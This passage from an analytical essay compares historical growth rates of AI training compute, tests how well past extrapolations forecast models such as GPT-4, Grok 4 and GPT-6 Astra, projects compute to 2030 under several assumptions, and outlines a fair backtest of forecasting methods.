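The longest window with the broadest sample gave the most accurate forecasts at both dates. The rate for large-scale models did much worse, although it was recent and described exactly the kind of model being forecast. It came from only 16 models, and Sevilla and colleagues warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise. In this case, ignoring the slowdown would have produced a better forecast.

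The two rows for milestone models best isolate the effect of window length, because they use the same kind of model. The shorter window's forecast was only slightly worse than the longer window's in January, but about twice as far off in July. Most of the difference between the best and worst forecasts in the table therefore comes from the choice of sample.

### Epoch AI's check from GPT-3

In 2024, Epoch AI calculated what training compute would have reached by the release dates of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra if it had grown steadily from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth of 4x a year gives 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra, while 5x a year gives 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. The estimates of the compute actually used, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fall between these projections.

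This is a retrodiction, a calculation of a past value using later information. Epoch AI had fitted its rates to data that already included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and it chose 4x to 5x a year from several summaries of those data. A rate chosen that way can hardly miss by much. A forecast is a harder test because nobody can adjust the rate, the sample or the starting model after the result is known.

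The next table extends two of Epoch AI's growth rates from before GPT-3, 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, to two later models, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) puts Astra at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, but stresses that such figures are estimates. Each entry is the forecast divided by the estimate, so 1 means they match.

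| Growth per year from GPT-3 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | Grok 4 (July 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Average error in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x (notable models before GPT-3) | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 4x | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| 4.7x (geometric mean of 3.2x and 6.9x) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 0.27 |
| 5x | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 0.39 |
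| 6.9x (frontier models before GPT-3) | 3.1 | 5.5 | 12 | 54 | 1.01 |

The geometric mean of the two earlier rates, 4.7x a year, would have been a good forecast. It is inside the range that Epoch AI recommended four years later, and its average error is much smaller than that of either rate alone. The errors happened to cancel because one rate was too low and the other too high, which may not happen again. This is a small example of the combined forecasts that Pesaran and Timmermann suggest when the right window is unknown.

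Even the growth rates from before GPT-3 differ somewhat from those a forecaster would have had in 2020. Epoch AI removed the later models from its 2024 database, but the database still includes older models that nobody had catalogued in 2020 and compute estimates made since then. The best-known published rate in 2020 was still OpenAI's, which would have overestimated GPT-4's training compute by a factor of 13 even when starting from GPT-3.

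Grok 4 and Astra came out after Epoch AI published its range of 4x to 5x growth a year, so both can be used to test it as a forecast. Extrapolating from Gemini Ultra, the largest known model at the time, gives 4.5 × 10²⁶ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025, which includes Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶. For September 2026 it gives 2.2 × 10²⁷ to 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, two to four times the estimate for Astra. A larger training run without a public estimate or a real slowdown could explain the gap.

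### What each rate gives for the end of 2030

The calculations below start from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 and compound a constant growth rate for 5.5 years. They show how much the result changes with the assumptions and are not meant as predictions. None of them accounts for limits on budgets, chips or the length of training runs.

The first four rates come from the fits discussed earlier. The last two rows keep the 4.2x rate as the geometric mean but compound the corresponding arithmetic mean. The standard deviation of the real yearly shocks is 0.8 in one of these rows and 0.4 in the other, as it might be if much of the measured variation were error in the estimates.

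| Assumption | Growth per year | Compute at the end of 2030 | Crosses 10²⁸ FLOP | Crosses 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier since 2018, with the AlphaGo systems | 3.3x | 3.6 × 10²⁹ | January 2028 | December 2029 |
| Frontier since 2018, without them | 4.2x | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | August 2027 | March 2029 |
| Top language models since 2020 | 5x | 3.5 × 10³⁰ | May 2027 | October 2028 |
| Frontier since 2010 | 5.3x | 4.8 × 10³⁰ | April 2027 | September 2028 |
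| Arithmetic mean, s = 0.4 | 4.5x | 2.1 × 10³⁰ | June 2027 | December 2028 |
| Arithmetic mean, s = 0.8 | 5.8x | 7.8 × 10³⁰ | March 2027 | July 2028 |

The dates in the last two rows are when expected compute crosses the threshold. As explained earlier, actual compute will usually cross it later.

The projections from the four rates differ by up to a factor of 13 at the end of 2030, but the length of the window accounts for only part of that. Using the frontier trend since 2010 instead of the one since 2018 raises the result 3.6-fold. Including or excluding two Go-playing systems from 2017, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, changes it 3.8-fold. Settling how much compute those two systems used could therefore reduce the disagreement about 2030 as much as settling the averaging window.

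Switching from the geometric to the arithmetic mean raises the result 1.6-fold if s is 0.4 and 5.8-fold if s is 0.8. To compare this with the effect of the window, write g₁ and g₂ for the log growth rates from two windows. Over H years, the windows' forecasts differ by a factor of

exp((g₂ − g₁)H)

and the two means differ by a factor of

exp(s²H/2)

The exponents for the window and the mean are both proportional to H, so whichever choice matters more does so at every horizon. For rates of 4.2x and 5.3x, the two choices have equal effects when s, the size of the real shocks, is 0.68. The mean matters more than the window only if s is above that. For the full range of rates, from 3.3x to 5.3x, the threshold is about 0.97. Nobody has a good estimate of s for training compute, so it isn't clear which choice matters more.

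The starting level matters about as much as the averaging window or the type of mean. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 depends on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague", and on an assumption about how far xAI scaled up training after Grok-3. If the true figure was half the estimate, every result in the table would halve, and the crossing dates would be five to seven months later.

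Starting from Astra instead of Grok 4 makes a larger difference. In September 2026, the four paths from Grok 4 were at 2.0 × 10²⁷ to 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, all above Astra's estimated 10²⁷. From Astra, the same four growth rates give 1.8 × 10²⁹ to 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP at the end of 2030. The fastest path crosses 10²⁸ FLOP in January 2028 and the slowest in August 2028, seven to nine months later than when starting from Grok 4. But Astra may not be the largest run of 2026, and Epoch AI's summary of key findings lists Grok 4 as the largest known run.

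The implied costs are another reason not to read the table as a prediction. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. If computing per dollar keeps improving 1.49x a year, the recent rate on Epoch AI's dashboard, a single run at the end of 2030 would cost about $40 billion on the slowest path (3.3x a year) and $530 billion on the fastest (5.3x). The first would be very expensive for one company, and the second would require spending on a national scale. Epoch AI notes that growth could also slow after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer.

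The 2022 projection gave much lower numbers for 2030, with a median of 10²⁸·⁷ FLOP and a range from 10²⁶·⁷ to 10²⁹·⁵. Grok 4 has already reached the bottom of that range. At the start of 2030, the 3.3x path reaches 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about twice the median, and the other three paths are above the top of the range. The 2022 numbers are lower mainly because that projection assumed a gradual return to Moore's law, while these paths assume no slowdown.

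### How to test the choices fairly

The three cases discredit a few practices. Extrapolating a growth rate from 15 selected models can give a forecast that is wrong by a factor of hundreds within three years, and extrapolating a recent rate from 16 large models also did badly. The cases cannot establish that one averaging window is generally best. The long window gave the most accurate forecast in 2022, but in 2020 it gave 3.2x or 6.9x depending on the sample, and neither was close. The cases also overlap, since GPT-3, Grok 4 and Epoch AI's estimates appear in more than one of them.

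The outcomes of these forecasts provide even less evidence about which type of mean to use. None of the three extrapolations compounded an arithmetic mean, and we cannot tell from one observed path whether a forecast was a good estimate of the median or of the expected value.

A fair test would make forecasts from many dates, using only the data available at each date. At the start of each year from 2016, say, a researcher would estimate growth from the preceding two, four and six years and from all years since 2010, then forecast compute one, two, three and five years ahead. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts of technology costs in much this way. Epoch AI's cross-validation, by contrast, did not require every model used for fitting to be older than the models being predicted.

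Each forecast should use the data as they stood on its date. The estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute was later revised, and that revision would change every forecast made from that model at the start of 2018 far more than any plausible choice of window. Few early snapshots exist. OpenAI's dataset of 15 systems dates from 2018, the 123 systems collected by Sevilla and colleagues from 2022, and Epoch AI's 333 estimates from 2024, so a strict test could begin only in 2018. A second test on the current database, cut off at each forecast date, would add earlier years and show how much the revisions matter.

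The researcher also has to define the outcome being forecast. The largest run is a poor target because a single release can turn a forecast that was 1.6 times too high into one that is nearly six times too low, as Grok-3 did. The average log compute of the ten largest models would change more smoothly. It also matters whether training compute means only the final run or all of a model's development. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for its development as a whole, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

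Errors should be scored in logarithms:

error = log₁₀(forecast / outcome)

An error of 0.3 means the forecast was twice the outcome, and −0.3 means it was half the outcome. The average error shows whether a method is consistently too high or too low, and the average squared error shows how far off it usually is. Results for different horizons should stay separate, because otherwise the five-year errors will dominate.

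This score favours the geometric mean because it rewards forecasts of the median. A fair test of the two means would use each method to produce a full probability distribution, then calculate both the median and the expected value from it. The researcher can then check how much probability each distribution gave to the actual outcomes, and whether about 90% of them fell inside the 90% ranges.

Even a well-designed test would have little data. Five-year forecasts made annually from 2016 to 2021 give only six outcomes, and their periods overlap. Four windows, three ways of measuring growth (geometric mean, arithmetic mean and log-linear fit) and two starting levels (the latest value and the fitted line) make 24 methods, and one of them is likely to look excellent by chance. The researcher should therefore choose a few methods in advance, and simulate the whole procedure on artificial random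 walks to see how large a difference between them could arise by chance.

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by recording their forecasts now. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. It opened in September 2025, so nobody can adjust the threshold or deadline to suit the result. But the result won't help forecasters choose between the rates in the 2030 table, because all four paths from Grok 4 cross 10²⁷ FLOP by early 2026. A question about the amount of compute at the end of 2027 would be only slightly more useful. The four paths then range from 1.0 × 10²⁸ to 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is a factor of about three, no more than the error Epoch AI allows in either direction for its best-documented models. The gap doesn't reach a factor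 of ten until 2030.
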